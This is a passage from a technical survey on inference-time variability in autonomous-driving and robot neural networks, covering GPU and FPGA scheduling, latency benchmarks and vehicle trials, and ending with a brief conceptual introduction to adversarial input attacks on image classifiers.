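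Other work on the CPU delays a network more directly when the network runs there too. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026) compared image classification on the GPU and the CPU of the same chip while the CPU was given other work. At 75% CPU load, the average time on the CPU rose from 14.5 to 73.7 milliseconds, while the average on the GPU stayed at about 10.6. Accuracy changed by less than 1%, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the fivefold slowdown.

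When several networks share an accelerator, a new request also has to wait for earlier ones, or compete with them for memory if they run at the same time. The simulations in *ML Inference Scheduling with Predictable Latency* (2025) allowed at most two batches of work on a GPU at once. In the worst workload, about 5% of GPU operations took more than 1.5 times as long as their profiles predicted.

Engineers could plan for such delays if they knew exactly how a GPU orders its work, but NVIDIA keeps much of this secret. Its drivers are also closed, so nobody outside the company can change them to improve the timing. An analyst has to assume the worst about whatever is hidden, which *Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism* (2026) cites as a reason calculated bounds for GPUs are so pessimistic.

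The chip's speed also changes. Many embedded computers lower their clock frequency to save power or avoid overheating, and at half the frequency the same arithmetic takes about twice as long. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing guarantees for inference of AI models in embedded systems*, point out that methods for lowering the frequency assume a fairly predictable workload, whereas the workload of AI models depends heavily on their data.

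### Why the longest observed time is not a bound

*Deep Neural Network Approach to Estimate Early Worst-Case Execution Time* (2021) lists three common ways to estimate a worst-case execution time: measuring many runs, calculating a bound from the program and a model of the processor (static analysis), or combining the two. Measurement is the most common in industry. Static analysis gives a true bound if the model is correct, but nobody can build a correct model of a processor whose inner workings are secret. This is the case for most GPUs, so engineers have to measure execution times on them.

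Suppose an engineer times 10,000 runs and the longest takes 90 milliseconds. If the runs are independent, the same calculation as for failure-free driving hours shows, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 3 runs in 10,000 would exceed this time. At 30 frames per second, up to about 32 frames an hour could still take longer. The test does not show how much longer, so those frames might take 91 milliseconds or 900. The calculation also assumes that conditions on the bench match those on the road. On the road, a crowded scene, a hot chip and a full queue may occur together, a combination that may never have occurred during the test.

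Timing measurements can themselves be unreliable. *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems* (2026) compared the times that software reported on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer, with signals observed from outside it. The two could diverge when other work interfered. In three runs with heavy writing to storage, the researchers could no longer match the outside signals to the software's records, although inference continued.

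### Eleven driving algorithms in 2022

Inference times in driving software already varied widely several years ago. Liu, Wang and Shi (2022), in *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving*, timed seven neural networks for perception and four conventional programs for localisation and planning. The table shows some of their results. The range is the difference between the slowest and the fastest run.

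| Algorithm | Task | Mean (ms) | Range (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | Object detection | 173 | 57 |
| Faster R-CNN | Object detection | 413 | 128 |
| LaneNet | Lane detection | 82 | 282 |
| PINet | Lane detection | 127 | 263 |
| Deeplabv3 | Labelling every pixel | 149 | 19 |
| A* | Route planning | 79 | 97 |

LaneNet was the fastest of the seven networks on average but had the widest range of run times. Its longest run took about 340 milliseconds, but more than 95% of runs finished within 160 milliseconds. If a scheduler reserved 340 milliseconds for every run, the computer would be idle for about 180 milliseconds or more in most runs.

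To find the causes, Liu and colleagues used a Jetson AGX Xavier, an embedded computer with the same chip as an NVIDIA board for cars. They switched off frequency scaling, ran the chip at full speed and used 1,800 street images from a public dataset. (They do not say which computer produced the figures in the table.) Faster R-CNN works in two stages, first proposing regions that may contain an object and then examining each one. The time it needed after inference was strongly correlated with the number of objects (0.98). LaneNet and PINet also work in two stages, first proposing individual pixels and then grouping them into lanes. YOLOv3 does everything in one pass, and most of the variation in its total time came from inference.

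Adding artificial rain of 200 millimetres an hour to the images cut PINet's average inference time from 229 to 190 milliseconds and that of Faster R-CNN from 321 to 309, because both networks found fewer candidates for lanes and objects. A monitor that checked only response times would have recorded an improvement while detection was getting worse.

Running a second network on the same computer raised the standard deviation of YOLOv3's inference time from 2% of the mean to about 15%. PINet's stayed at around 30%, because most of its variation came from its own post-processing on the CPU.

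Liu and colleagues then connected a localisation program, YOLOv3 and Deeplabv3 through ROS, which passes messages between programs and is popular in robotics research. Some results from the two networks now took almost four seconds. Another program combined the three sets of results, and the delay between its messages averaged 773 milliseconds and once exceeded ten seconds. These delays reflect the prototype more than production cars. The combining program accepted only results with timestamps less than 100 milliseconds apart, and a larger buffer made the delays less variable. Current hardware and software are also much faster than those of 2022. But even on a faster chip, the amount of post-processing still depends on the scene.

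### Crowded scenes in Apollo and Autoware

Pham, Costa and colleagues (2025), in *ADPerf*, tested more complete driving software, the open-source systems Apollo and Autoware. They used a desktop computer with an NVIDIA RTX 3090, so their times do not apply directly to an embedded computer. Apollo took an average of 116 milliseconds to find obstacles in a laser scan, but only 8 for a camera image and 4 to combine the results. Its laser detector could therefore handle about 8.6 scans a second, but the recorded data supplied 20, and Apollo dropped 52.7% of them.

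Twenty scans a second is twice Apollo's default rate, which makes the test harsher than normal use, but its average speed was too low even for the default of ten. Autoware needed 128 milliseconds per scan, which is also too slow for ten a second. Both systems process only the newest scan and discard any that arrived in the meantime, which keeps them from falling steadily further behind but loses information.

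In both systems, the time rose with the number of detected objects. Evidence about the densest scenes is scarce because Apollo found more than 50 obstacles in under 0.3% of nearly 300,000 scans. To fill this gap, Pham and colleagues altered recorded scans by adding noise next to obstacles, copying obstacles or moving them closer together. Copied obstacles slowed a version of Autoware's detector by 11.5 milliseconds on average and raised the estimated share of dropped scans to about 16%. They barely affected Apollo's detector, which was more sensitive to noise.

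The lost scans hardly affected a program that predicts where other road users will go. In the worst case, its predicted final positions shifted by 0.34 metres on average. The program never lost more than two scans in a row, and at ten scans a second it still had enough recent positions. But most of the cars in the recordings were parked, which left fewer moving cars for measuring an effect.

In a simulation of the whole Autoware system, the car at first changed lanes and reached its destination in 30 seconds. After the researchers added four vehicles to the adjacent lane, it stopped and never moved again, although they judged that it could have changed lanes safely. The share of scans that took more than 100 milliseconds rose from 13.8% to 23%, while detection accuracy stayed about the same. According to the researchers, the tracker deleted some vehicles after receiving no detections of them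 for more than a second. When these vehicles reappeared, they had no history, so the predictions were poor and the planner kept starting over.

If this explanation is right, the first failure was in timing, though a passenger would have noticed only that the car hesitated. But the four vehicles also made the planner's task harder. A run with the same vehicles and a faster detector would show how much of the problem was due to timing.

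### Two networks on one GPU

Unlike the tests on Apollo and Autoware, which varied the scene, *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, a study from the Universitat Politècnica de València, kept the network the same and varied what else was running. It compared three NVIDIA methods for sharing a GPU. Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets programs run side by side without guaranteed shares. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the hardware, including its memory, into separate partitions, but only certain GPUs support it, and the small Jetson boards do not. Green Contexts reserve some of the GPU's processing blocks for each program but leave the memory shared.

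For each of six networks, the researchers searched for the highest rate at which none of several thousand runs was late. They then ran two copies of the network at the same time, one at this rate and the other at a gradually increasing rate, and counted the late answers from the first copy.

On an A100, a large data-centre GPU, MIG kept the rate of late answers close to zero for a medium-sized network. With the largest networks, the rate was sometimes high despite the partitions. On the Jetson Orin Nano, Green Contexts failed to protect the first copy. The researchers found that running two networks together pushed the board to its power limit of about 20 watts, and the GPU's clock then dropped to about half its maximum. They repeated the test on the larger Orin AGX, which can draw 50 watts. With each network confined to the same number of processing blocks as before and the clock fixed at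 the Nano's maximum, the isolation was nearly ideal.

The software had divided the processing blocks correctly, but the two programs still shared a power supply. An engineer who measured each network alone would have missed this. Partitions also slow each network down. On half of the Nano's GPU, the highest rate each network could sustain without late answers fell from 33 to 18 images a second for ConvNeXt Large, the biggest network, and from 127 to 70 for the small ResNet18.

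### Three accelerator cores on an FPGA

Aromolo and colleagues chose an FPGA because FPGAs allow more control over timing. They used an AMD board with three copies of AMD's Deep Learning Processor Unit (DPU), an accelerator that engineers load onto the FPGA. A single DPU has quite stable inference times, but with three, the group found that AMD's standard software caused problems.

Round-robin assignment gives networks to cores in turn, regardless of how long they take. With three cores, the fourth network always joins the first. In the group's measurements, ResNet-50 takes up to 286 milliseconds, EfficientNet-Lite up to 67 and SqueezeNet up to 52. If ResNet-50 is first and SqueezeNet fourth, SqueezeNet may need 338 milliseconds in total. On a core with EfficientNet-Lite, it would need no more than 119.

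Each core also processes requests in order of arrival without interrupting any, so an urgent network may have to wait for every other network on its core. The cores share memory, so the time one network needs also depends on what the other cores are doing.

The remedy had to work around largely closed software. To place a network on a chosen core, the group first loads tiny dummy networks until the software's internal counter reaches that core. The remedy sends each core only one request at a time and keeps the rest in its own queue, sorted by priority. It also splits each network into two to four pieces so that urgent work can run between them.

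The group added a circuit that gives each core a third of the memory bandwidth. A core that has used up its share must wait for the next period. When measuring a network, the researchers replaced the other two cores with circuits that request data as fast as they can, and recorded the longest of 10,000 runs. DPUs are closed designs too, so the longest recorded time is not a proven maximum. It is still much stronger evidence than an ordinary test would give, because the group made the interference as bad as they could.

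To measure the gain, the researchers generated 500 random workloads for each combination of load and number of networks, from 4 to 12. They calculated how many would meet all their deadlines, then ran them on the board to check for missed deadlines. With a free choice between two, three and four pieces, their method beat the standard software at every setting. They show the gain as curves and give no overall figure, but describe the lead as large, especially with many networks. With only four networks, the standard software sometimes did better than splitting each network into three or four pieces, because each cut adds some work.

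### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of the order in which jobs run when three networks share one accelerator. The urgent network finds pedestrians, needs 12 milliseconds and has a deadline of 50 milliseconds. A second network reads road signs and needs 25 milliseconds, and a third labels the road surface and needs 40 milliseconds. All three execution times are worst-case, and each network has at most one job running or waiting.

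| Rule | The urgent network may wait for | Longest response |
|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | 25 + 40 ms | 77 ms |
| Priorities, no interruption | 40 ms | 52 ms |
| Priorities, others in pieces of at most 10 ms | 10 ms | 22 ms |

In a first-in, first-out queue, both other jobs may be ahead of the urgent one, and the longest response is the sum of all three times. This is the same formula that Aromolo and colleagues use for the standard DPU software. With priorities, the urgent job overtakes anything that is still waiting, but it cannot stop a job that has just begun. The worst case is then

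R = B + C,

where C is its own time and B is the longest uninterrupted stretch of any less urgent job. Here that is 40 + 12 = 52 milliseconds, which misses the deadline by 2. If the other networks are in pieces of at most 10 milliseconds, B falls to 10 and R to 22. The chip is equally fast in all three cases.

Running the networks in pieces delays the 40-millisecond network. Suppose the urgent network runs every 50 milliseconds, the other two run every 200, and all three requests arrive together. The urgent network finishes at 12 milliseconds and the 25-millisecond network at 37. The 40-millisecond network then starts, and the urgent network's next request arrives at 50. If the networks run whole, that request waits until the 40-millisecond network finishes at 77. If they run in pieces, the urgent network gets the accelerator when a piece ends at 57 and holds it until 69, so the 40-millisecond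 network finishes at 89. The engineer has to check that this delay is acceptable and that the cuts do not add too much time.

### What the remedies cost

Real networks are harder to split than this example suggests, because engineers can cut them only between certain layers and the pieces may be very uneven. When Aromolo and colleagues cut ResNet-50 into four, the longest piece still took up to 211 milliseconds, so a pedestrian network on the same core could wait that long. Splitting also adds work, which affects small networks most. SqueezeNet's worst-case time was 52 milliseconds in one piece, but the worst cases of its four pieces add up to 101 milliseconds. The pieces were never all slow in the same run, and the longest complete run took 60 milliseconds. The calculation must still use 101, because nobody can rule out a run in which all four are slow.

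Buttazzo describes another method, which gives priority to nearby objects. A laser scanner finds the objects and measures their distances, and the software cuts the matching regions out of the camera image for the network. The network can also deliver a rough answer after a few layers and a better one later if there is time. The method saves work on distant objects, but if the scanner misses an object, the software doesn't cut out a region for it. Distance is also an imperfect measure of urgency, since a parked car two metres away may matter less than a motorcycle approaching from fifty metres. Buttazzo says that fast objects should get more frequent updates.

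Memory budgets stop one core from slowing another, and in Aromolo and colleagues' measurements they barely lengthened inference. But a core with a fixed third of the bandwidth cannot use the rest when the other cores are idle, so a network that needs a lot of data might run more slowly than necessary.

*DARIS* (2025), which presents a GPU scheduler, describes an earlier system that runs one network at a time and gets predictable times, but leaves part of the GPU unused. *Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism* instead imposes a fixed order on some of the operations within a GPU job. This cut the calculated worst-case time by up to 32.8% compared with existing methods, and the measured time by up to 21.3%.

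Predictable processors address the cause of the variation in inference time. In *MultiVic*, each core has a small memory that no other core can use. A management core moves data in and out on a timetable that the engineers fix before the program runs. Only the large main memory still has varying access times, and the timetable must allow for the longest one. The timetable works only if the flow of data does not depend on the input, which is true of standard image networks but not of designs that skip layers for easy images.

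MultiVic's developers have so far tested it only as an FPGA prototype, on a single kind of calculation. The best version would need about 4.3 seconds to multiply two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices. This takes about 2.1 billion multiplications and additions, so the rate is roughly half a billion operations a second. Liu and colleagues list 32 trillion for the Jetson AGX Xavier, but that is the manufacturer's peak figure, not a measured result, so the two are not strictly comparable. A dedicated chip would also be faster than an FPGA. Still, MultiVic is far from running a car's full set of networks, and its developers have yet to build the compiler that would load a complete network onto it.

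It is hard to say which remedy is best overall because the groups tested their methods on different chips and networks, and Lee and colleagues note that there is no standard benchmark for real-time inference.

### Is a fast average enough?

A developer could object that all this is unnecessary if the network is fast enough. In the medical-device experiment, inference on the GPU took 10.6 milliseconds on average, and 99% of runs without extra load finished within 10.9 milliseconds. With a deadline of 100 milliseconds, a run could take nine times as long as usual and still meet it. A company might reasonably spend its money on a faster chip rather than a scheduler.

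The measurements support this for some systems. In the Valencia experiments on the Orin AGX, copies of ResNet18 did not disturb each other under any method, because the small network left much of the GPU unused. A large margin is a reasonable basis for a timing argument if the accelerator runs one network or a few small ones, the clock frequency is fixed and the board stays well below its power limit. The software must also detect a late answer and either do without it or switch to a simpler backup model. The work after inference needs a limit as well. If the software keeps only the 200 boxes with the highest scores, it compares at most 19,900 pairs, and an engineer can time that case. However, the software may then discard a box that contains a child.

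The margin has to allow for the slowest conditions, because the average can be misleading. LaneNet's longest run took more than 328 milliseconds, which is four times its average. A margin that was ample for one network may also disappear when the manufacturer adds a second network in a software update.

Late answers are also unlikely to be spread evenly over a journey. A detector that slows down when there are many objects may be late for several scans in a row while the car crosses a busy junction. Even if 99% of answers in an hour of driving are on time, the late ones could cover 36 seconds, all at such junctions.

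## Trials on whole vehicles and robots

An open-loop bench test runs the software on recorded images. It can count the software's late responses at a busy junction, but it cannot show whether the car would have hit anything, because the software's output does not affect the images. In a closed-loop test, the software drives the car on a road or in a simulator, and its actions change the camera images it receives next.

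If a network steers half a degree too far to the right, the error looks small in each image of a recorded drive, because a human driver kept the car in the middle of the lane. On the road, the same error puts the car 44 centimetres off its line after 50 metres. The network then receives images from near the edge of the lane, which are rare in recordings of good drivers, so its next error may be larger.

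Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) at the University of Wisconsin-Madison ran both kinds of test on the same models. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* proposes TRIAGE, a procedure for teams that want to equip their own vehicle with a driving model that someone else trained.

### What more training data can repair

A model that drives its developers' car well may drive another vehicle badly. Huang and colleagues group the causes of this problem by the fix each would need.

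A sensing gap exists when the vehicle's sensors do not capture what the model needs. More data from the same sensors cannot close it. A model with a wide image can do anything that a model with a narrow image can, since it can ignore the edges, but the narrow-image model cannot match it when the right decision depends on something outside the narrow view. A model can infer some missing information, such as distance from a single image, but it cannot infer that a car is approaching from beyond the edge of the picture. When the group cropped images to 60% of their width and height, the place the car would reach two seconds later lay outside the picture in 79.7% of turning frames.

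A latency gap exists when a network's output arrives later than the control software needs it. Further training changes the network's weights but normally not the amount of arithmetic. In the group's measurements, further training changed one model's inference time by 0.18% and made another model 13% slower.

The third kind, a distribution gap, arises when operating conditions differ from the training data, and more data can repair it. Huang and colleagues further trained a simulator-trained network on real city driving. After 20,000 frames, its average error against the human driver's path had fallen from 8.0 to 1.4 metres. But after the first 1,000 frames, darkening the images changed its plans 2.4 times as much as it had before the further training, and compressing them changed its plans 3.4 times as much. A team that collects only a little local data could therefore make its network more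 sensitive to such changes in the images.

The gaps are less distinct than these definitions suggest. With the 60% crop, further training of the ReCogDrive model removed 88 to 90% of the extra error on turns, provided the part that processes images could adapt too. With a 30% crop, the figure was 76%. A model can also learn to predict where a cyclist will be at the end of a known delay. Huang and colleagues accept this for predictable motion, but no training can enable a model to detect a pedestrian who stepped off the kerb after the camera took the image.

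### A deadline the model cannot meet

The group tested the effect of a latency gap in a driving simulator, using SimLingo, a model that is among the best on a standard closed-loop benchmark. SimLingo takes about 600 milliseconds to produce each plan. The researchers set a 500-millisecond deadline and made the car repeat its last command whenever a plan was late. SimLingo then covered 48 to 58% of the route length and collided on 80 to 90% of routes. It had no collisions in another of the group's tests, which had no deadline.

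ORION, a model that needs 1,020 milliseconds, never left the start. A missed deadline can thus make a car dangerous or leave it unable to drive. The researchers chose a deadline that these models could not meet, so the runs show how severe the failure is, but not how often manufacturers would let it happen.

The simulator tests also showed that a sensing gap can be hard to notice. With images cropped to 60%, an older network called TCP completed about as much of its routes as before, but the share of routes with a collision rose from 6.7% to 40%.

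### Old plans and old commands

The collisions depended partly on what the car did while it waited for new instructions. A command might be "turn the steering wheel five degrees to the left", while a plan is a line on the ground for the car to follow over the next few seconds. If a new plan is late, the control software can compare the car's position with the old line many times a second and steer back towards it. Software that repeats an old command does so without checking the car's position, so errors build up.

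If the repeated command makes the car's acceleration wrong by a, then after a delay t the car is

½ × a × t²

away from where it should be. For an error of 1 m/s², this is about 13 centimetres after half a second and 1.1 metres after 1.5 seconds, so three times the delay produces nine times the error. With an old plan, Huang and colleagues show that the added risk is at most proportional to the difference between the old plan and a fresh one, as long as the steering software reliably corrects deviations. On an empty straight road this difference is close to zero. On turns it can be large: for one model, the point that moved most shifted by an average of 1.36 metres in half a second.

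An old planned path is no safer than an old command if someone has since stepped into the road, because the path may pass through where that person is standing.

In the simulator, the group froze the camera image in random bursts of up to three seconds while SimLingo kept planning with the car's current speed and position. Collision rates stayed near normal. The group also compared tracking plans with holding commands on a real van at 5.4 km/h. The safety driver took over three times in 6.1 minutes with tracked plans and four times in 7.4 minutes with held commands. A rater who did not know which method was in use attributed one takeover to an outdated command, and that takeover occurred with held commands. A single event is very weak evidence, so the support for tracking plans comes mainly from the calculation and the simulator.

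### Higher scores and slower answers

SimLingo is not unusually slow for a recent model. Many new driving models are vision-language-action models, built from networks trained on images and text. Others are world models, which learn to predict how a scene will develop. Huang and colleagues timed both kinds, along with older driving networks, on an otherwise idle RTX A6000, a workstation GPU. The scores in the table come from NAVSIM, a benchmark that uses recorded drives to rate plans from 0 to 100 for safety, comfort and progress. The last column shows how far a car travels at 50 km/h during one inference.

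| Model | Type | Score | Inference (ms) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | Older network | 84.1 | 69 | 1.0 |
| DiffusionDrive | Older network | 88.1 | 85 | 1.2 |
| DriveVLA-W0 | World model | 90.3 | 485 | 6.7 |
| ReCogDrive | Vision-language-action | 90.4 | 513 | 7.1 |
| DriveVA | World model | 91.2 | 947 | 13.2 |
| AutoVLA | Vision-language-action | 89.4 | 1,249 | 17.3 |
| Curious-VLA | Vision-language-action | 89.8 | 4,067 | 56.5 |

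The older networks took 63 to 85 milliseconds, and the newer models took roughly 500 to 4,000. TCP was the fastest but has no score here. DriveVA scores 3.1 points more than DiffusionDrive but takes eleven times as long. It uses one front camera, whereas DiffusionDrive uses three cameras and a laser scanner. More computing time does not guarantee a better score, since the two slowest models score below DriveVA.

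A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 1.4 metres every tenth of a second. If it brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in about 12 metres. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, it would travel about 21 metres before braking and about 33 metres in total.

### The van in Wisconsin

The group then applied the whole procedure to a full-size electric van. The van's factory front camera failed the first check because its view was only 24.7 degrees wide, while the models that use cameras needed 64 to 110 degrees. It also overexposed its images, and on one 24-minute drive 97% of its frames were more than half white. The researchers fitted three wide-angle cameras, which solved the problem for most of the models they were considering.

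The researchers allowed 1.2 seconds from the newest camera image to the finished plan and required 95% of plans to meet this limit. The van had the same type of GPU as the laboratory, but inference times on the van differed from those in the laboratory. ReCogDrive's median inference time was 513 milliseconds in the laboratory and 627 milliseconds when running alone on the van. It rose to 1,334 milliseconds with the van's usual programs running, then fell to 741 milliseconds after the researchers closed the display tools.

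Five of the six models measured on board met the time limit for inference alone, but only three met it when measured from image to plan. The two with the highest scores, DriveVA and ReCogDrive, were too slow. DriveVA typically needed 1.03 seconds for inference and another half second for preparing images, publishing the plan and similar work. In that time, the van's control software, which acts every 10 milliseconds, ran about 150 steps.

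The models then drove a 143-metre route with a straight and a right turn, at no more than 14.4 km/h and with a safety driver ready to take over. The group also ran LTF with added delays and other changes. In the table, plan age is the time since the camera took the newest image used to make the current plan.

| Configuration | Median plan age (s) | Trips completed |
|---|---|---|
| DriveVLA-W0 | 1.48 | 4 of 5 |
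| LTF | 0.80 | 5 of 5 |
| Latent-WAM | not reported | 5 of 5 |
| DriveVA | not reported | 0 of 5 |
| ReCogDrive | not reported | 0 of 5 |
| LTF, 0.5 s added | 1.59 | 3 of 3 |
| LTF, 1 s added | 2.34 | 3 of 3 |
| LTF, 2 s added | 3.88 | 0 of 2 |
| LTF, side cameras blacked out | 0.82 | 0 of 2 |
| LTF, trained further on local data | 0.83 | 0 of 2 |

TRIAGE selected DriveVLA-W0, the highest-scoring model that passed both checks. DriveVLA-W0 completed at least four of its five trips, as the group required. The two models with higher scores completed none, and LTF, which has the lowest score in the earlier table, completed all five.

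The timing check predicted the outcome for all five models, but lateness may not be the reason DriveVA and ReCogDrive failed. ReCogDrive missed the limit by 4 milliseconds, which Huang and colleagues agree is too little to explain its takeovers. They consider DriveVA the clear case of failure from lateness. However, the delayed LTF completed all its trips with plans 2.34 seconds old, slightly older than DriveVA's, which had a median age of 2.26 seconds in the earlier runs at 5.4 km/h. The rater blamed errors in the plan itself for four of the seven takeovers in those runs. DriveVA's plans also arrived less often than the delayed LTF's, which may have made its driving worse. A trial of DriveVA on a faster computer would help show whether its plans were too late or wrong for this road.

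The delayed LTF runs are better evidence about timing because the researchers changed only the delay. With one extra second of delay, the steering wheel moved in steps and the safety driver felt the van jerk. With two extra seconds, the steering swung further and further from side to side until the van left its lane.

Tests on recorded data would have missed the last two failures in the table. On a trip that a person drove, LTF's plans were typically 0.77 metres from the path driven without the side cameras, and 0.73 metres with them. When the version without side cameras drove the van, it drifted out of its lane on the straight both times. The version with further training had cut its average error on a separate recording from 1.12 metres to less than 0.9, but when it drove the van, it drifted steadily to the right on both trips. Huang and colleagues do not establish why. A small steering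 error that builds up, as in the half-degree example, would fit what they saw.

### Delays outside the network

LTF's inference took 0.06 seconds on the van, but on hand-driven trips a plan was ready about 0.77 seconds after a camera took the oldest of the three input images. For 0.63 seconds of that time, the software was waiting for the last image, usually from a side camera. A GPU ten times as fast would have saved about 0.05 seconds.

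*A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (He and Shi, 2025) reports a similar problem in a full-size vehicle running Autoware.Universe, a version of Autoware. Its programs exchange data through ROS 2, the successor to ROS. The sender converts each laser scan or image into a message, and the receiver converts it back. The paper separates the time for this communication from the rest, and the computing times below are the differences between its figures.

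| Stage | Total (ms) | Communication (ms) | Computing (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing sensor data | 90.8 | 75.9 | 14.9 |
| Finding the vehicle's position | 31.0 | 12.1 | 18.8 |
| Detecting and tracking objects | 280.9 | 168.9 | 112.0 |
| Planning | 119.2 | 112.5 | 6.7 |
| All stages | 521.9 | 369.5 | 152.4 |

Communication between programs accounted for 71% of the average delay. At 50 km/h, the vehicle would travel 7.2 metres during the average delay, 5.1 of them during communication. Halving all the computing times would shorten this distance by about one metre. The longest delay was 1.42 seconds, in which the vehicle would travel almost 20 metres. These figures exclude the sensors' own delay and the brakes' response time.

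He and Shi propose letting programs on the same computer read sensor data from shared memory. They estimate that this would cut the average to about 290 milliseconds, but part of that figure is a projection. On the vehicle, they replaced only the data path for finding its position, and position updates rose from 7.5 to 9.5 a second. Their figures for rare long delays also need some caution, because the maximum they list for object detection is lower than the 99th percentile, which is impossible.

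### How far speed-up methods close the gap

For the large new models, inference is still the biggest part of the delay, and several groups are trying to shorten it. *Trailblazer-F* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) works with two models, SimWAM and DriveWAM, that start from a random path and improve it in ten steps. Each step normally starts only after the previous one finishes. In Trailblazer-F, a small network predicts the results of all ten steps, and the large model checks the predictions in parallel. The large model accepts the predictions before the first one that is too far off, corrects that one and calculates the remaining steps in the usual way.

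On a server GPU, this cut SimWAM's average inference time from 460 to 199 milliseconds and DriveWAM's from 1,016 to 655. Both models' benchmark scores changed by less than 0.1 points. On a Jetson AGX Orin in a vehicle, SimWAM's average fell from 1,710 to 870 milliseconds and DriveWAM's from 5,105 to 3,733. At 50 km/h, a car would still travel 12 metres during one SimWAM inference and 52 during one DriveWAM inference.

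The group tested three rival methods on the server GPU. They ran 1.2 to 2 times as fast as the original models, while Trailblazer-F ran up to 2.3 times as fast. The newer models in the Wisconsin comparison take about 6 to 60 times as long as the older networks, so speedups of this size close only a small part of the gap. The small network alone would be fast enough, at 74 milliseconds for SimWAM, but using it alone lowers the score from 86 to 34.

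Trailblazer-F also makes the timing less predictable, because the number of accepted guesses depends on the scene. On the Orin, the standard deviation rose from 49 to 149 milliseconds for SimWAM and from 262 to 778 milliseconds for DriveWAM. If the large model rejects the first guess, it must still calculate nine steps after the check, so that plan takes at least as long as before and the worst-case time does not improve.

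Hu and colleagues also tried SimWAM on a real vehicle during an overtaking manoeuvre. In the four moments they show, at speeds of up to 2.6 metres per second, the accelerated model's paths stay close to the original ones. They do not report how often the vehicle completed such manoeuvres.

### Robots under changed conditions

Huang and colleagues also applied their checks to six models for robot arms. Inference took between 27.5 and 385 milliseconds. Cropping the image changed the arm's planned movements 1.6 to 2.4 times as much as lowering the resolution to the same number of pixels. The tests used recordings, so they do not show whether an arm would have dropped an object.

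*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) reports a much larger trial on real robots at the Toyota Research Institute, with 1,800 attempts at tasks such as turning a mug upright or coring an apple. Each control network made 50 attempts per task and condition, in random order, and the evaluators did not know which network was running. Success rates fell on most tasks when the team changed the objects or the workstation. Networks first trained on about 1,700 hours of varied demonstrations coped better overall than networks trained on a single task. In simulation, the networks with varied training were clearly better on 3 of 16 tasks under normal conditions and on 10 of 16 under changed ones. This supports the Wisconsin group's view that more data can repair a distribution gap.

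Rotating a robot's camera can reduce its success rate far more than dimming the light. *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes a robot that succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts in normal light and 46 of 50 when the light was about a tenth as bright. After the researchers rotated the camera's view by about 13 degrees, it succeeded in only 11 of 50. A knock to the camera bracket could plausibly cause a similar rotation.

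The small effect of dim light may be due more to the camera than to the network. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) tested four control networks on a real arm and found that the images were barely darker in dim light because the cameras had compensated. Automatic exposure cannot compensate for everything, and in *RoboLight* (2026) a change in the colour of the light reduced success more consistently than a change in its brightness or direction. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found that extra objects on the table did the most harm and lighting the least.

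Late answers affect robot arms differently from cars, because many arms can stop and wait. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, added delays of 100 and 200 milliseconds to a two-armed robot whose network plans one second of movement at a time. When the robot paused until each new plan was ready, it got less done as the delay grew. Two other methods averaged overlapping plans, which is risky because an old plan may pass above an obstacle and a new one below it, so their average hits it. With either added delay, these methods shook the arms so violently that they triggered the robot's protective stop.

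Black and colleagues' own method keeps the movements that the robot will make while it calculates a new plan, and fits the rest of the plan to them. It lost no performance at either delay. A follow-up, *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025), points out that this method adds computing time and copes poorly with long delays. The follow-up instead simulates the delay during training. Training can therefore help a robot tolerate a delay without making the answer arrive sooner.

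### How much a small trial can show

With only a few trips per model, luck plays a large part. If a model completes half its trips on average, the probability that it completes at least four out of five is

5 × 0.5⁵ + 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.19,

so it would pass the Wisconsin group's acceptance test almost one time in five. Even LTF's perfect record is compatible with a true success rate of 55%, because such a model completes five trips in a row about 5% of the time. DriveVLA-W0 passed with one takeover in about 700 metres, which would be unacceptable in a car without a safety driver.

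Robot trials have the same problem. In the dim-light experiment, the whole loss came from one task, where successes fell from ten out of ten to seven. With seven successes in ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 35 to 93%. *RoboLight* warns that even with 20 attempts per task and type of lighting, the results may partly reflect differences in where the objects started.

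The Wisconsin trial also used only one van, one rater and quiet roads. The safety driver's takeovers prevented any crashes, so nobody knows how many would have happened without them. The van's low speed matters most for the timing results. Huang and colleagues call the 1.2-second limit conservative because LTF still completed its trips with plans 2.34 seconds old. At its top speed, the van travelled 9.4 metres in 2.34 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in 0.67 seconds, so a limit that was cautious on this route could be far too long in city traffic.

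## Attack and hardware-fault experiments

In the trials on cars and robots, nobody was trying to make the system fail. An attacker can search for the sticker, memory bit or radio message that does the most harm, so a situation that would almost never arise in ordinary driving may still matter. Random hardware faults, unlike attacks, are not chosen to do harm.

An attacker can target a neural network's input, its stored weights or the software around it, and each requires a different kind of access. Someone with a printed poster can manipulate the input from the roadside. To change the weights, an attacker usually has to run a program on the same computer. Attacking the software requires a connection to it, such as Bluetooth or the internet, and knowledge of a flaw.

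### Why a small change can move the output

The simplest possible network multiplies each brightness value in an image by a weight and adds up the results. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels has 1,228,800 such values. Suppose every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001, and an attacker may change each value by at most 8/255 of the full brightness range, or about 3%. She raises the values with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights. All the changes then push the score the same way, and it moves by

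1,228,800 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 38.5.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. They typically move the score by √1,228,800 × 0.001 × 8/255, or about 0.035, which is 1,100 times less. In the earlier bird example, a gap of 4 between two scores gave 98.2% confidence.

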